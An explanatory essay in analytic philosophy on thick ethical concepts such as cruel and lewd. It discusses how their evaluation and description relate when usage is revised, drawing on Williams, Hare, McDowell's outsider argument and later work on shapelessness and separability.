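# Can the evaluation in a thick concept survive a change in its description?

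## Thick concepts and the ways they can be revised

A thick concept is one whose use normally both evaluates a thing and describes it in some detail. Cruel, courageous and lewd are standard examples. Someone who calls an act cruel normally condemns it and also conveys that someone suffered and someone else was content with that. Someone who calls a soldier courageous praises him and implies that he faced a risk. Philosophers contrast these concepts with thin ones such as good, bad, right and wrong, which evaluate with little or no description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, thick concepts outside ethics include terms for judging thinkers, such as open-minded and gullible, and terms for judging works of art, such as banal and gracious.

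People sometimes change their minds about what counts as cruel, or about whether lewd behaviour is objectionable. The evaluation in the concept might then carry over to the new cases, change, or be left with nothing to apply to. Which of these happens depends on how the evaluation and the description are connected, and philosophers have disagreed about that since the middle of the twentieth century.

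The description in a thick concept is the non-evaluative part or aspect of what the concept conveys. The description in selfish, for example, has to do with putting oneself before others. The extension of a concept is everything it correctly applies to, so the extension of selfish is every selfish act and person, including those nobody has noticed. The valence of an evaluation is whether it is positive or negative.

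The line between describing and evaluating is hard to draw without taking sides. For example, many philosophers who believe in evaluative facts will reject a definition of evaluating as expressing an attitude instead of stating a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead gives examples, listing square, gold and wombat as descriptive and good, bad and ought as evaluative. The description in a thick concept is also hard to state. Most people can recognise cruelty, but they would struggle to say what all the ways of being cruel have in common without using the word cruel.

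A concept is also different from a word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* treats concepts as, roughly, the meanings of words. The difference matters for revision because speakers can keep a word and come to mean something else by it.

### Williams and Hare

The term "thick concept" comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He seems to have adapted it from "thick description", which Gilbert Ryle and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz had used for accounts of conduct that include people's intentions and the local meaning of their actions. Such descriptions need not evaluate anything. Williams had in mind notions such as treachery, brutality and courage, which in his words "seem to express a union of fact and value".

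Bernard Williams described the application of thick concepts as both world-guided and action-guiding. It is world-guided because the facts determine whether the concept applies. A person can be wrong to call someone a coward, and people who have learned the concept can agree on whether it fits a new case, often without discussion, though some disputes at the margin may have no answer. It is action-guiding because the fact that a concept applies often gives someone a reason to do or avoid something. The reason need not be decisive. An act's cowardice counts against it, but other considerations may count for more.

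Williams held that thin concepts guide action without being world-guided. Matti Eklund (2011), in *What are Thick Concepts?*, objected that the application of good also seems to depend on what the world is like. Samuel Scheffler pointed to concepts such as fair, autonomy and consent, which are hard to classify as thick or thin, and Williams later agreed that thickness comes in degrees. T. M. Scanlon (2003), in *Thickness and Theory*, suggested that thin concepts chiefly lack a rich evaluative point of view, and that they have little factual content as a result. These doubts don't affect clear cases of thick concepts, such as cruel, courageous and lewd.

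R. M. Hare had drawn a similar distinction more than thirty years before Williams. In *The Language of Morals* (1952) he separated primarily evaluative words from secondarily evaluative ones, and he later equated the two classes with thin and thick terms. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare thought that words of both classes have an evaluative meaning and a descriptive meaning. The evaluative meaning is the more firmly attached of the two in a thin word, and the reverse is true in a thick word.

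This is close to a claim about revision, since it suggests which meaning will change when people's values do. Someone who comes to admire a different sort of person will still use "good" as praise but will apply it to different people. Someone who loses faith in the work ethic will presumably still call the same hard-working people "industrious", but with less approval.

Hare also had an account of how the two meanings combine. In the version that Williams reports, calling an act cruel amounts to saying that it has a certain character and that one ought not to do acts of that character. The descriptive content steers the concept around the world, and a "prescriptive flag" travels with it. It follows that for any thick concept there could be a second concept that picks out exactly the same things and evaluates none of them. Williams denied that there is any reason to expect this. People extend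 a concept to new cases in the light of the interest that it serves, he argued, so someone who ignored that interest might have no way of telling how to go on. (John McDowell had built an argument on such an outsider a few years earlier.)

Separability is the view that a thick concept's evaluation and description are distinct components that can in principle be separated. Inseparability is the view that a thick concept is both evaluative and descriptive but has no such distinct components.

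### Four changes that look alike

At least four different things can happen when people start or stop applying a thick word. They are easy to confuse because they may all look the same from the outside, as when a speaker calls something cruel that she would not have called cruel the day before.

A concept's criterion is the condition a thing must meet to fall under the concept. Suppose an act is cruel if it inflicts serious suffering on a creature for amusement or convenience. This criterion is much too simple, and the cases of cruelty below are imaginary, but they are enough to distinguish the kinds of change.

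| Change | Example | Criterion | Extension | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a new fact | Someone learns that fish suffer and calls more acts cruel | Same | Same, though beliefs about it change | Same |
| Extension revision | A community widens cruel to include neglect | New | Wider | Meant to stay the same |
| Valence revision | A speaker stops condemning what is lewd | Same | Same | Lost or reversed |
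| Giving the concept up | Another speaker drops the word lewd | Same for remaining users | Same | Same for remaining users |

An angler who believes that fish feel nothing might leave his catch to suffocate on the deck because killing each fish is a nuisance, and see no cruelty in it. If he then learns that fish suffer, the criterion he already held implies that leaving them there was cruel all along, and that he had counted too few acts as cruel. He can condemn what he did without making any new decision about values. Williams treated corrections of this kind as a sign that people who use thick concepts can have knowledge, because they withdraw or change a judgment when they find they were wrong about the circumstances.

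Suppose a man's dog is starving because he cannot be bothered to feed it. His community knows all the relevant facts and calls him careless but not cruel, because he has not inflicted any suffering. A generation later, their children call him cruel. They have learned nothing new about dogs, but their criterion for cruelty now includes letting suffering go on as well as inflicting it. They mean to condemn the man as severely as their parents condemned people who beat their dogs. This is extension revision, a change in what a concept covers while its evaluation is meant to stay the same. People may come to condemn neglect as severely as the old cases, or the word may lose some of its force as it spreads.

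A remark by Eklund suggests a way to tell these two cases apart. He determines what a community systematically applies a word to by considering which applications its members would settle on as they learned more about each case. More information was enough to change the angler's mind, but no amount would have changed the minds of the parents in the dog story, if the story describes them accurately.

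Real cases will often be less clear. The children may insist that neglect was always cruel and that their parents failed to see it. Since nobody can state the criterion for "cruel" in full, we may be unable to tell from past use whether the children changed the concept or came to understand it better. The fish case can also involve revision. An angler who accepts that fish suffer but still sees nothing cruel on the deck may have had a criterion that covered only some animals. If so, he revises that criterion if he later adds fish.

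*Lewd* raises a different problem. Eklund takes its description to be an overt display of sexuality, which he admits is a simplification. Many people regard *lewd* as an objectionable thick concept, one whose built-in or usual evaluation ought to be rejected. Scanlon distinguished reasons for applying a thick concept in one way rather than another from reasons for using the concept at all. The argument over neglect is about how to apply *cruel*. Somebody who sees nothing wrong with overt sexual display doubts whether to go on using *lewd*, though she doesn't dispute how other people apply it. She can act on that doubt in more than one way.

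Valence revision is a change in, or loss of, a concept's evaluation while its description stays the same. For example, a speaker who used to condemn lewd displays might still call the same displays "lewd" but stop condemning them. She could signal this with scare quotes or her tone of voice, and in time she might even use the word as praise. A temporary reversal does not amount to valence revision. Simon Blackburn imagined a reveller complaining that last year's carnival was not lewd enough, and Hare noted that someone may enjoy an act precisely because it is cruel. Either person could later go back to condemning lewdness or cruelty, so a single remark is poor evidence that anyone's concept has changed. A valence revision of "cruel" would need people who sort acts into cruel and not cruel exactly as everyone else does, but never find anything wrong with the cruel ones. That is harder to imagine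 than the same change in "lewd", perhaps because so few people doubt that cruelty is bad.

She can instead stop using the word, as Oscar Wilde did when he said that "blasphemous" was not a word of his. Eklund points out that this refusal doesn't change the facts. If some acts are lewd, a person who won't say so is only declining to express certain truths. Similarly, in Philippa Foot's example, a dried plum is still a prune even if the person eating it dislikes the word. Someone who gave up "cruel" could likewise speak only of suffering and who caused it, but that would not help the fish on the deck.

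A person can also stop using a word without losing the concept. Wilde knew well what people meant by "blasphemous". Williams compared a similar position to that of an outsider who hears school slang. If pupils call a school building "Weeds", and only pupils may use the name, an outsider cannot properly say that Robertson is at Weeds, but he can say that the pupil who said so spoke the truth.

Williams thought a more drastic loss was possible. He imagined a society whose members all use the same thick concepts and hardly ever reflect on them. Once a member asks whether these are good ways to judge people, she may lose the concepts, and then she can no longer know what she used to know by applying them. He concluded that in ethics "reflection can destroy knowledge". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that she could lose her old convictions without losing the concept. She might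 keep it and give it a new evaluative point, for instance by using a term of praise as a criticism, or she might put it aside as unsuited to her outlook. On that reading, what Williams described as a loss of knowledge could be a valence revision or a decision to stop using a word.

### What each side has to explain

A further question is whether a revised concept is still the same concept. Eklund approached it by imagining communities that speak English with a single difference. One community applies "good" to the things we call good but uses the word to condemn, or neutrally. Another uses it to praise, as we do, but applies it to different things. The second community seems to mean what we mean by "good". With "athletic", the result is reversed, and people who apply the word to the same things share our meaning whether or not they admire athletes. For "lewd", Eklund found it more plausible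 that either change would alter the meaning. He called arguments of this kind speculative. Because the differences he imagined are large, they do not show how much change is needed to alter a word's meaning, or whether extending "cruel" to cover neglect would be enough.

The fish case does not help decide between Separability and Inseparability, because both sides can say that the angler applied an unchanged concept to newly discovered facts and that the condemnation came with the concept. The other three changes are harder for both sides to explain.

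A defender of Separability can easily explain valence revision, in which the speaker keeps the description of "lewd" and discards the evaluation. It is less clear why so many people who reject the evaluation give up the word, when they could use it without condemning anything. Extension revision is even harder to explain. If condemnation was attached to inflicting suffering, the defender has to explain why it should also attach to neglect, and why widening "cruel" to cover neglect seems reasonable when widening it to cover, say, loud music would not. The defender can reply that evaluation helps to fix the extension, but must then explain how it does so while remaining a separate component.

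A defender of Inseparability can readily explain why neglect counts as cruel, since people who grasp the point of calling things cruel can see that neglect belongs with the rest. Lewd is harder to explain, because the speaker who no longer condemns lewd behaviour still picks out the same displays as her neighbours, and she seems to have kept something that lets her do so. If the concept never had a separate description, the defender must say what she kept. Perhaps she has formed a new concept that happens to cover the same things. Or perhaps she is following her neighbours' usage from the outside, but then the defender must still explain how she can be right about cases that they have not yet judged.

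## McDowell's argument that an outsider could not track a thick concept

A speaker who has stopped condemning lewdness still seems able to tell which displays her neighbours will call lewd. In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), the philosopher John McDowell gave a reason to doubt that anyone could do this from a description alone. He imagined a fairly close-knit moral community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who watches how its members use the word for it. The outsider can observe every act they praise, and he knows who did what, to whom and with what result. McDowell asked whether the outsider could learn from this to predict which new acts they will call by the same name.

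McDowell thought someone could follow a community's usage without sharing its admiration. But the outsider in his argument proceeds "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". Williams, who took up the argument in 1985, agreed that a perceptive observer can anticipate how people use a concept whose values he rejects, but only if he grasps its evaluative point in imagination. An anthropologist would presumably do this routinely, but *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg 2007) points out that the thought experiment does not require anyone to have been in the outsider's position.

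### The premises

McDowell never used the term "thick concept", but later writers have applied his argument to thick concepts in roughly this form:

1. If a thick concept splits into an evaluation and a non-evaluative description that covers exactly the same things, then someone could master the concept's extension without understanding its evaluative point.
2. Nobody could master its extension without understanding its evaluative point.
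3. So the concept does not split into an evaluation and a non-evaluative description that covers exactly the same things.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes McDowell to mean that mastering a word's extension is being able to apply the word correctly to new cases and recognise one's own mistakes with it. Premise 1 looks safe on this reading, because if the description covers the right things and anyone can understand it, the outsider can apply it and ignore the evaluation.

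Premise 2 is the one that needs support, and examples from the philosopher Margaret Little help show why people find it plausible. She wrote that it might be cruel to kick a dog, tease someone who is sensitive or forget a friend's party invitation, but that causing the pain of a spinal tap is not cruel. Little thought it impossible, not merely hard, to say what the cruel acts share without using the concept of cruelty.

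Suppose the outsider first takes cruelty to be causing pain. Kicking the dog fits, and so does the teasing, if hurt feelings count. But a doctor who performs a spinal tap also causes pain, so he adds that the person causing it must not be trying to help. That excludes the doctor, but it still includes an examiner who fails a weak student and a footballer who makes a hard, fair tackle. He might then try the simple criterion from the previous section, that an act is cruel if it inflicts serious suffering for amusement or convenience. The forgotten invitation doesn't fit, since the host was not amused and saved herself no trouble. Some people will say that forgetting an invitation is thoughtless rather than cruel, but it is hard to see how they could argue this without discussing what is so bad about cruelty.

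The same feature can also count in opposite directions. In one of Simon Kirchin's examples, refusing chocolate to a small child who badly wants it might be cruel, but it might be kind if the reason is concern for her teeth. If somebody has just hurt her feelings, sharing the chocolate might be kinder still, even if it is bad for her teeth.

The outsider could try to cover all such cases by adding that the pain must be undeserved or excessive. Croom (2010), in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, objects to a similar move with "courageous". Someone who slaps every crying baby in a hospital so that he can read in peace shows strength and determination in the face of conflict, but not courage. We could exclude him by requiring an appropriate amount of determination, or by ruling out foolish and degrading acts, but then the outsider would be relying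 on an evaluation.

These examples show only that short descriptions fail. R. M. Hare thought the outsider could track a thick concept perfectly well. He imagined a hard-bitten person who recognises the qualities that others call kind but does not esteem them. When someone turns up with slightly different qualities, the hard-bitten person can predict that the others will esteem those qualities too and call the newcomer kind. Hare was surprised that anyone relied on such a weak argument.

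Blomberg replies that Hare assumed what was in dispute, because his observer already has a descriptive sense of "kind" to extend and the qualities he recognises are purely descriptive. Hare also wrote as if his opponents thought that an observer must accept a community's values, which McDowell and Williams both denied. Blomberg concedes, though, that neither explained what it is to grasp an evaluative point in imagination if this is neither accepting the evaluation nor finding a description that serves the same purpose. This leaves a clash of intuitions. Blomberg puts the burden of proof on Hare, because Hare needs the outsider to succeed with every thick concept, while McDowell's side needs him to fail with only one. That seems fair, but it does not show that premise 2 is true.

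### New cases and following a rule

Premise 2 depends mostly on new cases. An outsider could memorise every act the community has ever called cruel and still have no idea whether its members will call the next one cruel. A critic may answer that these acts must share something the members are responding to, since otherwise the members would not be applying a concept at all.

McDowell thought that non-cognitivists, who hold that moral statements chiefly express attitudes such as approval and do not report moral facts, could not easily reject this demand. If they gave up the idea that each evaluative word corresponds to an independent feature, he argued, they would have trouble showing that people who use such words are making judgments, "as opposed to a kind of sounding off".

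He used Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following to resist the demand. Croom explains the idea with a child, Jones, who has correctly answered several addition problems, all with numbers below 57. We naturally say that he has grasped the rule for "plus". But his answers fit another rule equally well, one that Saul Kripke called "quus", on which you add the two numbers if both are below 57 and otherwise answer 5. They also fit rules on which the answer for larger numbers is always 6, or always 7. If Jones answered 7 when asked for 67 + 92 and insisted that this is how the rule continues, his claim would be consistent with all his earlier answers.

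On McDowell's view, which he drew from Wittgenstein, people go on in the same way because they have trained in a shared practice and have come to react alike. He thought it explains nothing to say that Jones's mind had engaged with the wrong rule, as if each rule were a rail that already stretched through every future case. Any mental state that we attribute to Jones from his answers goes beyond those answers, so it gives us no extra reason to expect one continuation rather than another.

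If even addition has no rail that people could trace without this training, a critic can hardly insist that "cruel" must have one. This defends premise 2 against the critic's claim that it must be false, but gives no reason to believe it is true. McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice.

The discussion of rules may even damage premise 1. Blomberg, following Gerald Lang, points out that if past use never settles future use, an outsider who had found exactly the right description could still go wrong with the next case, so his failure would not show that there was no such description. Croom complains that Lang and Blomberg neglect McDowell's attack on the mental half of the picture, the wheel as opposed to the rail, but it isn't obvious how that attack helps premise 1. A simpler defence is that the outsider has had the same training as everyone else in ordinary descriptive words such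 as "red" and "heavy". If a description made up of such words covered all cruel acts, he could follow it as reliably as anyone follows any rule.

Blomberg also argues that non-cognitivists can answer the argument without settling whether premise 2 is true. Simon Blackburn, for example, denied that consistency requires everything we react to in a given way to belong to one natural kind. He thought it enough that we worry when we react differently to two cases and can't draw a distinction between them. Blomberg concludes that the argument is remarkably weak against non-cognitivism, considering how often philosophers rely on it. But Blackburn's point concerns what counts as a consistent judgment, so it leaves open whether an outsider could master "cruel", and therefore whether any description covers the same things as "cruel".

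### What the premises support

Philosophers have drawn at least three conclusions from this argument, and often without distinguishing them.

One conclusion is that Descriptive Equivalence is false. This is the claim that every thick concept has the same extension as some purely non-evaluative description that a person could understand on its own. The premises count directly against it, since a single thick concept that the outsider could not master would be a counterexample.

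Another conclusion, Inseparability, would follow only if every account with separate components included a description that covers the same things as the concept, as Hare's account did. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) sets out an account of that kind for "tactful", on which an act is tactful if and only if it has a specific set of non-evaluative features and is good because it has them. On Hare's view, someone who judges one act good for having those features must judge every other act with them good too. An outsider could therefore identify all the tactful acts by those features alone.

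Roberts then shows that other separable accounts avoid the problem. "Tactful" might mean, roughly, good because of certain features that have to do with concern for other people's feelings, where the word's meaning does not specify which features. The description and the evaluation are still distinct, but an outsider with only the description would apply the word too widely, because a long, clumsy speech of condolence can be full of concern for the widow's feelings without being tactful. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka have proposed analyses along these lines. Blackburn gave a different kind of example, in which people say "fat" with a sneer but decline to say it of Luciano Pavarotti because they think him too magnificent for contempt. Their contempt helps determine whom they call fat in that tone, but nobody would doubt that being fat is distinct from the contempt.

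So Separability could be true even if premises 1 and 2 are both true. Many writers, including Williams and Hilary Putnam, have taken the argument to show more than this.

The remaining conclusion is Shapelessness, the claim that the things an evaluative concept covers have no unifying non-evaluative similarity. This claim is about the things themselves, whereas Descriptive Equivalence is about a description that somebody could come to possess. Roberts argues that McDowell mainly had Shapelessness in mind, and that he meant it to apply to all evaluative concepts, including thin ones. One of McDowell's targets was J. L. Mackie, who thought that each evaluative word must have a matching non-evaluative feature in the world but did not think that the feature was part of the word's meaning.

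McDowell began with supervenience, the principle that there can be no evaluative difference without a non-evaluative one. If two acts are alike in every non-evaluative respect, then either both are cruel or neither is. McDowell pointed out that this doesn't imply that all cruel acts have something non-evaluative in common. Supervenience requires only that each cruel act differ in some non-evaluative respect from every act that is not cruel, so kicking a dog and forgetting an invitation could both be cruel without having anything else in common.

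If Shapelessness is true, the outsider fails because he is looking for a similarity that does not exist. But he might fail for other reasons. Roberts allows for accounts on which a non-evaluative pattern exists but is too hard to detect without making the evaluations. On such accounts, any actual outsider would fail even though Shapelessness is false. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen (2014) found no direct argument for Shapelessness in the literature. The strongest conclusion he found anyone openly drawing was Kirchin's, that for all we know Shapelessness is true, and Väyrynen added that for all he knows it is false.

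Shapelessness would not establish Inseparability either. On a separable account, tactful acts could still be good because of features that vary from case to case without any pattern. Roberts concludes that defenders of Inseparability need both Shapelessness and the claim that calling an act tactful evaluates it without calling it good.

### A description that only inquiry could find

People used the word "water" competently long before chemists discovered that water is H2O. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that evaluative concepts are similar. A non-evaluative description might cover exactly the cruel acts, although nobody could find it by thinking about what "cruel" means. An outsider might still discover it through research and use it to master the concept.

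Little's examples do not exclude this. They suggest that people who are fully competent with "cruel" cannot say what cruel acts have in common. That is some evidence that the word's meaning does not include a description of what they share, because competent speakers should in principle be able to say what they mean. But nobody in 1700 could say what all samples of water had in common either, although they were all H2O.

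A defender of McDowell can answer by strengthening premise 2 so that it rules out mastery through research as well as through reflection. The argument then becomes an argument for Shapelessness, which the encyclopedia takes to be its real conclusion. Väyrynen thinks the defender needs this stronger reading anyway, because a claim about meaning alone would not count against most of the intended opponents. A crude hedonist, for example, can accept that "good" does not mean "pleasant" and still say that goodness is the same thing as pleasantness, because he may regard this as a discovery about goodness and not a definition of "good".

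The thought experiment supports the stronger premise much less well, though. An outsider probably could not master "cruel" by watching a village for a few months. It is much less clear that he would fail if he had unlimited time, a complete record of the villagers' verdicts and every non-evaluative fact about each case. He could search the verdicts for a pattern without understanding them, and whether he succeeded would depend on whether there was one.

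### The argument from learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that there must be a pattern in the acts we call cruel. A child hears people call a limited number of acts cruel, then applies the word to acts nobody has mentioned to her, and mostly agrees with everyone else. If the acts in her sample had nothing in common, they could not have taught her how to continue.

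The authors look for it in non-evaluative facts, because our moral judgments respond to those facts. They describe someone whose verdict on an act changes with each new piece of descriptive information. She thinks the act wrong when she learns that it broke a promise, changes her mind when she hears that breaking the promise saved a life, and changes it back when she hears that many more people died as a result.

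Defenders of Shapelessness agree that there is a pattern but take it to be evaluative. In Roberts's terms, the concept has an evaluative shape, since what unites tactful acts is that they are tactful. Leaving a conversation quietly can be tactful, and so can staying in it and drawing attention to oneself. Even a rude interruption can be tactful if it stops someone from making an embarrassing blunder. On this view, the child learns to see what these acts share as she comes to care about the things her elders care about.

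This answer leaves the learning itself unexplained. Everything that reaches the child through her eyes and ears seems describable without evaluation. Blackburn thought that anyone who wants to explain moral judgment as part of nature must assume that different judgments result from different natural features of the cases. He also thought that concepts with a shape should be easier to teach, and so more common. He regarded "funny", "gross" and "divine" as shapeless, but "cruel" and "courageous" as having shape. If he was right about "cruel", it was a poor example for Little to choose.

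Blomberg reports Jonathan Dancy's reply that it is at least possible for a natural creature to master a shapeless concept. Dancy appealed to two ideas from psychology. In connectionist models, a network learns from examples by adjusting many small connections, without being given a rule. According to prototype theories, people classify a new thing by how closely it resembles typical examples, and the members of a category need not all share a single feature.

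This may not rescue both premise 2 and Shapelessness. Suppose the child learns "cruel" through overlapping resemblances to typical cases. If the resemblances are non-evaluative, an outsider could in principle learn them too, and premise 2 is false. A defender of Shapelessness might still say that a large set of overlapping resemblances is not a similarity that unites the cases. Roberts notes that defenders of Inseparability have to say something like this, because they must deny that a long list of alternatives, covering the features of every tactful act, amounts to the property of being tactful. If the resemblances are evaluative, both claims can stand, but then the appeal to networks and prototypes does not explain how the child came to notice them.

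Jackson, Pettit and Smith have another argument, which does not depend on learning. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reports their charge that Shapelessness violates the principle that predicates apply to things because of how those things are, and concludes that they give no compelling reason to reject Shapelessness. McDowell's remark about supervenience suggests a reply. The dog-kicker's act and the forgetful host's act may each be cruel because of how that act is, without the two being alike in any non-evaluative way.

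The argument from learning is a stronger objection than the argument from predication. It gives a reason to think that some regularity connects the cases of cruelty, while only intuition supports premise 2. It does not prove that cruelty has a simple description, or even one that a person could write down.

### Words that outrun description without evaluating

Väyrynen is willing to suppose that nobody can say what all cruel acts have in common without using "cruel", but he doubts that this has anything to do with evaluation. It seems equally hard to say what all painful things have in common without using "painful", which he thinks is not an evaluative word.

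In his other example, biologists who study the form of organisms classify structures partly by their role in development, which can stay the same despite large changes in the underlying genes. Removing a gene may have no effect because other genes do the same job, while removing a small group of cells may badly disrupt development. So there may be no way to say what structures of one type have in common except in terms of form, yet nobody concludes that these classifications are evaluative.

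If Väyrynen is right, the outsider's difficulty with "cruel" could be an ordinary case of a word whose meaning cannot be put in other words. It would not show that the community's evaluation determines what counts as cruel, because the outsider could have the same difficulty even if the word's meaning contained no evaluation.

Defenders of McDowell have two replies. The first is to deny that the example of pain is neutral. Roberts assumes that a defender of Inseparability will count suffering as an evaluative notion, and the same might be said of "painful", but this doesn't help with the biological example. The second is to accept Väyrynen's examples and say that McDowell expected them, because he thought that even continuing a series of numbers requires immersion in a practice. Väyrynen answers that anyone who says this must be ready to draw the same large conclusions in every other field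 where a description can't fully capture how a word is used, and that few of McDowell's followers seem willing to do so. The second reply also weakens the argument about thick concepts, because if every practice is closed to outsiders in this way, the fact that cruelty is closed to them shows nothing special about evaluation.

Väyrynen also suspects that many evaluative words only seem shapeless because what they apply to changes with the context. Old redwoods and old bumblebees have no age in common, but within a conversation about either, the standard is simple. "Selfish" may work similarly. Suppose that in some context people count as selfish if they prefer a benefit for themselves to a benefit at least ten units greater for others. Everyone who is selfish by that standard meets the same threshold, and an outsider could understand the threshold without thinking of it as selfishness.

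The outsider would still have to know where the threshold for "selfish" lies in the next conversation. A defender of McDowell could say that people set it by asking how much self-preference is objectionable in the circumstances, which would make the threshold depend on an evaluation. Väyrynen leaves open how contexts fix such standards. His point seems stronger for "selfish", which may depend on a single quantity, than for "cruel", where the victim's suffering, the agent's motive and the relation between them all seem to matter.

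### Attaching a value to a description

Suppose some people want to keep condemning cruelty whatever happens to the word. They write down a non-evaluative description that fits every act they have called cruel so far, and they resolve to condemn whatever fits it. Their description is "causing pain to a creature that has not agreed to it". It covers the dog and the teased friend but not the patient who consented to the spinal tap. Then a doctor performs a spinal tap on a baby who may have meningitis. The baby has not agreed to it, so by their own rule they must condemn the doctor. They will no doubt amend the description, but to do so they will rely on their ability to see that the doctor was not cruel, which the description was meant to make unnecessary.

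If Descriptive Equivalence fails for "cruel", every amended description will need further amendment. A condemnation attached to the description will eventually apply to something that is not cruel or miss something that is. How much this matters depends on why Descriptive Equivalence fails. If a pattern exists but is too complicated to state, successive descriptions could still come closer to it, and a later one might be good enough for most purposes. If Shapelessness is true, the fact that a description fits all the old cases gives us much less reason to expect it to fit a new kind of case.

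If premise 2 is true of "cruel", the children in the previous section would also have needed more than a description to extend the word to the neglected dog. They would have had no complete description to change while keeping the condemnation, so they must have relied on some understanding of what was bad about the older cases. That is compatible with Inseparability, and also with a separable account on which the evaluation helps determine which cases the word covers.

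McDowell's side claims only that the outsider would fail with some thick concepts, so the outsider might succeed with others. If "overt display of sexuality" covered exactly what people call lewd, an outsider could follow the word "lewd" by applying that phrase, and a speaker could drop the condemnation and go on using the word as before. But the phrase also fits a couple who kiss at length at their wedding, and few guests would call that lewd. If the guests make an exception because they see nothing improper in the kiss, a speaker who has given up the idea of impropriety will need either to imagine how the guests see it or to find a further description that explains the exception.

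## Analyses that split a thick concept into an evaluation and a description

Philosophers who accept Separability disagree about whether the meaning of a thick word includes a neutral description that covers exactly the things the word applies to. Hare thought it does. Several later defenders of Separability think the description is incomplete, and that people need an evaluation to tell what the word applies to. So on Hare's analysis, the children who began to call neglect cruel adopted a new concept, while on some of the later analyses they may only have changed their minds about what is bad.

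### A complete description plus an evaluation

On Hare's analysis, someone who calls an act cruel says that it has certain descriptive features and condemns it for having them. Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, find the same form of analysis in C. L. Stevenson and in Blackburn's early writing. They defend Separability, but they accept this form of analysis only for words such as "Kraut", an insult whose description is simply "German". They think it fails for "courageous" and "kindly".

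On Hare's analysis, changing the evaluation in a thick concept is simple. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a speaker who uses "chaste" without its evaluation still expresses a descriptive concept that covers the same people. So someone who gives up the sexual morality behind "chaste" still has everything she needs to apply the word.

Many people who reject the morality associated with the word "lewd" still avoid using it. Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, describes two versions of the simple analysis. On the conjunction model, a speaker describes a thing and adds an attitude, which she could leave out. On the licensing model, the conventions of the language allow her to use the word only if she has the attitude. The licensing model could explain why these people avoid "lewd": if the word follows that model, a speaker who no longer disapproves of lewd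 displays has to find another word for them.

The neglected dog is a harder case for Hare. Suppose "cruel" once meant "inflicts serious suffering for amusement or convenience, and is bad for doing so". The children who call the dog's owner cruel must then mean something else by the word, because their description includes letting suffering go on. Changing the description changes the concept, even if the word and the condemnation stay the same. The parents who said the owner was not cruel and the children who say he was could therefore both be right.

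The children and their parents would still disagree about something, since the children think neglect is bad in the way that beating a dog is bad, and their parents did not. Elstein and Hurka concede that disagreement also remains in a similar case, where one person thinks a just distribution is an equal one and another thinks it matches people's merits. On the simple analysis, these two contradict each other about what makes a distribution good but have different concepts of justice. Yet they seem to be arguing about whether a single shared concept applies, and Elstein and Hurka prefer an analysis that allows this.

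Nor does the analysis explain why the children's condemnation should spread to neglect in particular, since the old concept gives them no reason to choose this new description over another. (Speakers sometimes redefine a word deliberately, so as to keep its praise or blame and direct it at something new.)

### Burton's particular instances

On a simple analysis, a "selfish" act is one that puts the agent before others and is bad for doing so. Stephan Burton proposed a small change to this analysis in 1992. On his version, the act is bad "in virtue of some particular instance of" putting oneself first. Similarly, "courageous" means good in virtue of some particular instance of sticking to one's guns at great personal risk.

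On this analysis, putting oneself first is no longer enough to make an act selfish, because some such acts are not bad. Whether one is bad depends on details and circumstances that the meaning of "selfish" does not specify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a person who benefits himself when he could have given the same benefit to each of two others may not be selfish, but might be if there were seven others.

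This allows a word to apply to new cases without changing its meaning. Suppose nobody in a town used to think it selfish for a husband to go fishing every evening while his wife looked after the children, but a generation later people do. Everyone always agreed that he put himself first, so the description already fitted him. People have only changed their minds about whether it was bad to put himself first in that way.

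But the change has to stay within the description. Elstein and Hurka point out that, for many words, Burton's description would have to be a list of alternatives. A just distribution, for example, might be one that is equal, or proportional to merit, and so on. If need was not on the list, people who started to divide things according to need would have to change the meaning of "just" before they could call the result just.

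Burton also denied that the instances that make things good or bad have some narrower feature in common that the other instances lack. The town's verdict on the fisherman may therefore not give it a general rule for judging the next husband. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of what determines which details matter. The analysis is circular if people can identify those details only by relying on their understanding of selfishness.

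### Leaving the good-making properties open

Elstein and Hurka think that there is a general rule but that it is not part of the word's meaning. On their first pattern of analysis, the meaning specifies a type of property and says that some properties of that type make things good, without saying which ones. They offer "distributively just" as an example. A distribution x is distributively just, roughly, if:

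1. x is good;
2. x has certain properties, which the meaning of the word leaves unspecified, simply as a distribution; and
3. those properties make any distribution that has them good.

This rules out some uses of the word. Helping a stranger can't be distributively just, because it is not a distribution. The generosity of the people who brought about a division of goods can't make it just either, because that is a fact about the division's origin. But the formula does not determine whether justice requires equal shares or shares that match people's merits. To find that out, one has to judge which of these makes a distribution good.

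Jonathan Dancy objected that there is no such thing as too little descriptive meaning, because any amount would be enough to give some neutral word its whole meaning. Elstein and Hurka accept that the descriptive part of "just" covers all distributions, but not all distributions are just. The description can help to determine what "just" applies to without fully determining it.

Suppose a village has twelve loads of firewood for three people who each live alone. The elders give them four loads each and call this just. Their grandchildren come to think that people should get what they need, so they give six loads to a sick woman, four to an old man and two to a healthy young one, and they call the elders' division unjust. On Hare's analysis, "just" used to mean "equal, and good for being so", and the grandchildren have replaced that concept with another. On the first pattern, the word means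 what it always meant. The grandchildren have changed their view of what makes a distribution good, and they contradict the elders about whether four loads each was just.

Elstein and Hurka distinguish the intended extension of a thick word, which depends on what its users believe to be good, from its actual extension, which depends on what is good. Only the intended extension has changed in the village. If there are truths about what makes distributions good, the same divisions were just before and after the change, and at least one generation was wrong about them. The villagers are rather like the angler who learned that fish suffer, but he needed only a fact about fish, whereas the elders might have known everything about the firewood and the people who wanted it and still have insisted on equal shares. The village case is therefore a change in evaluative belief rather than an extension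 revision.

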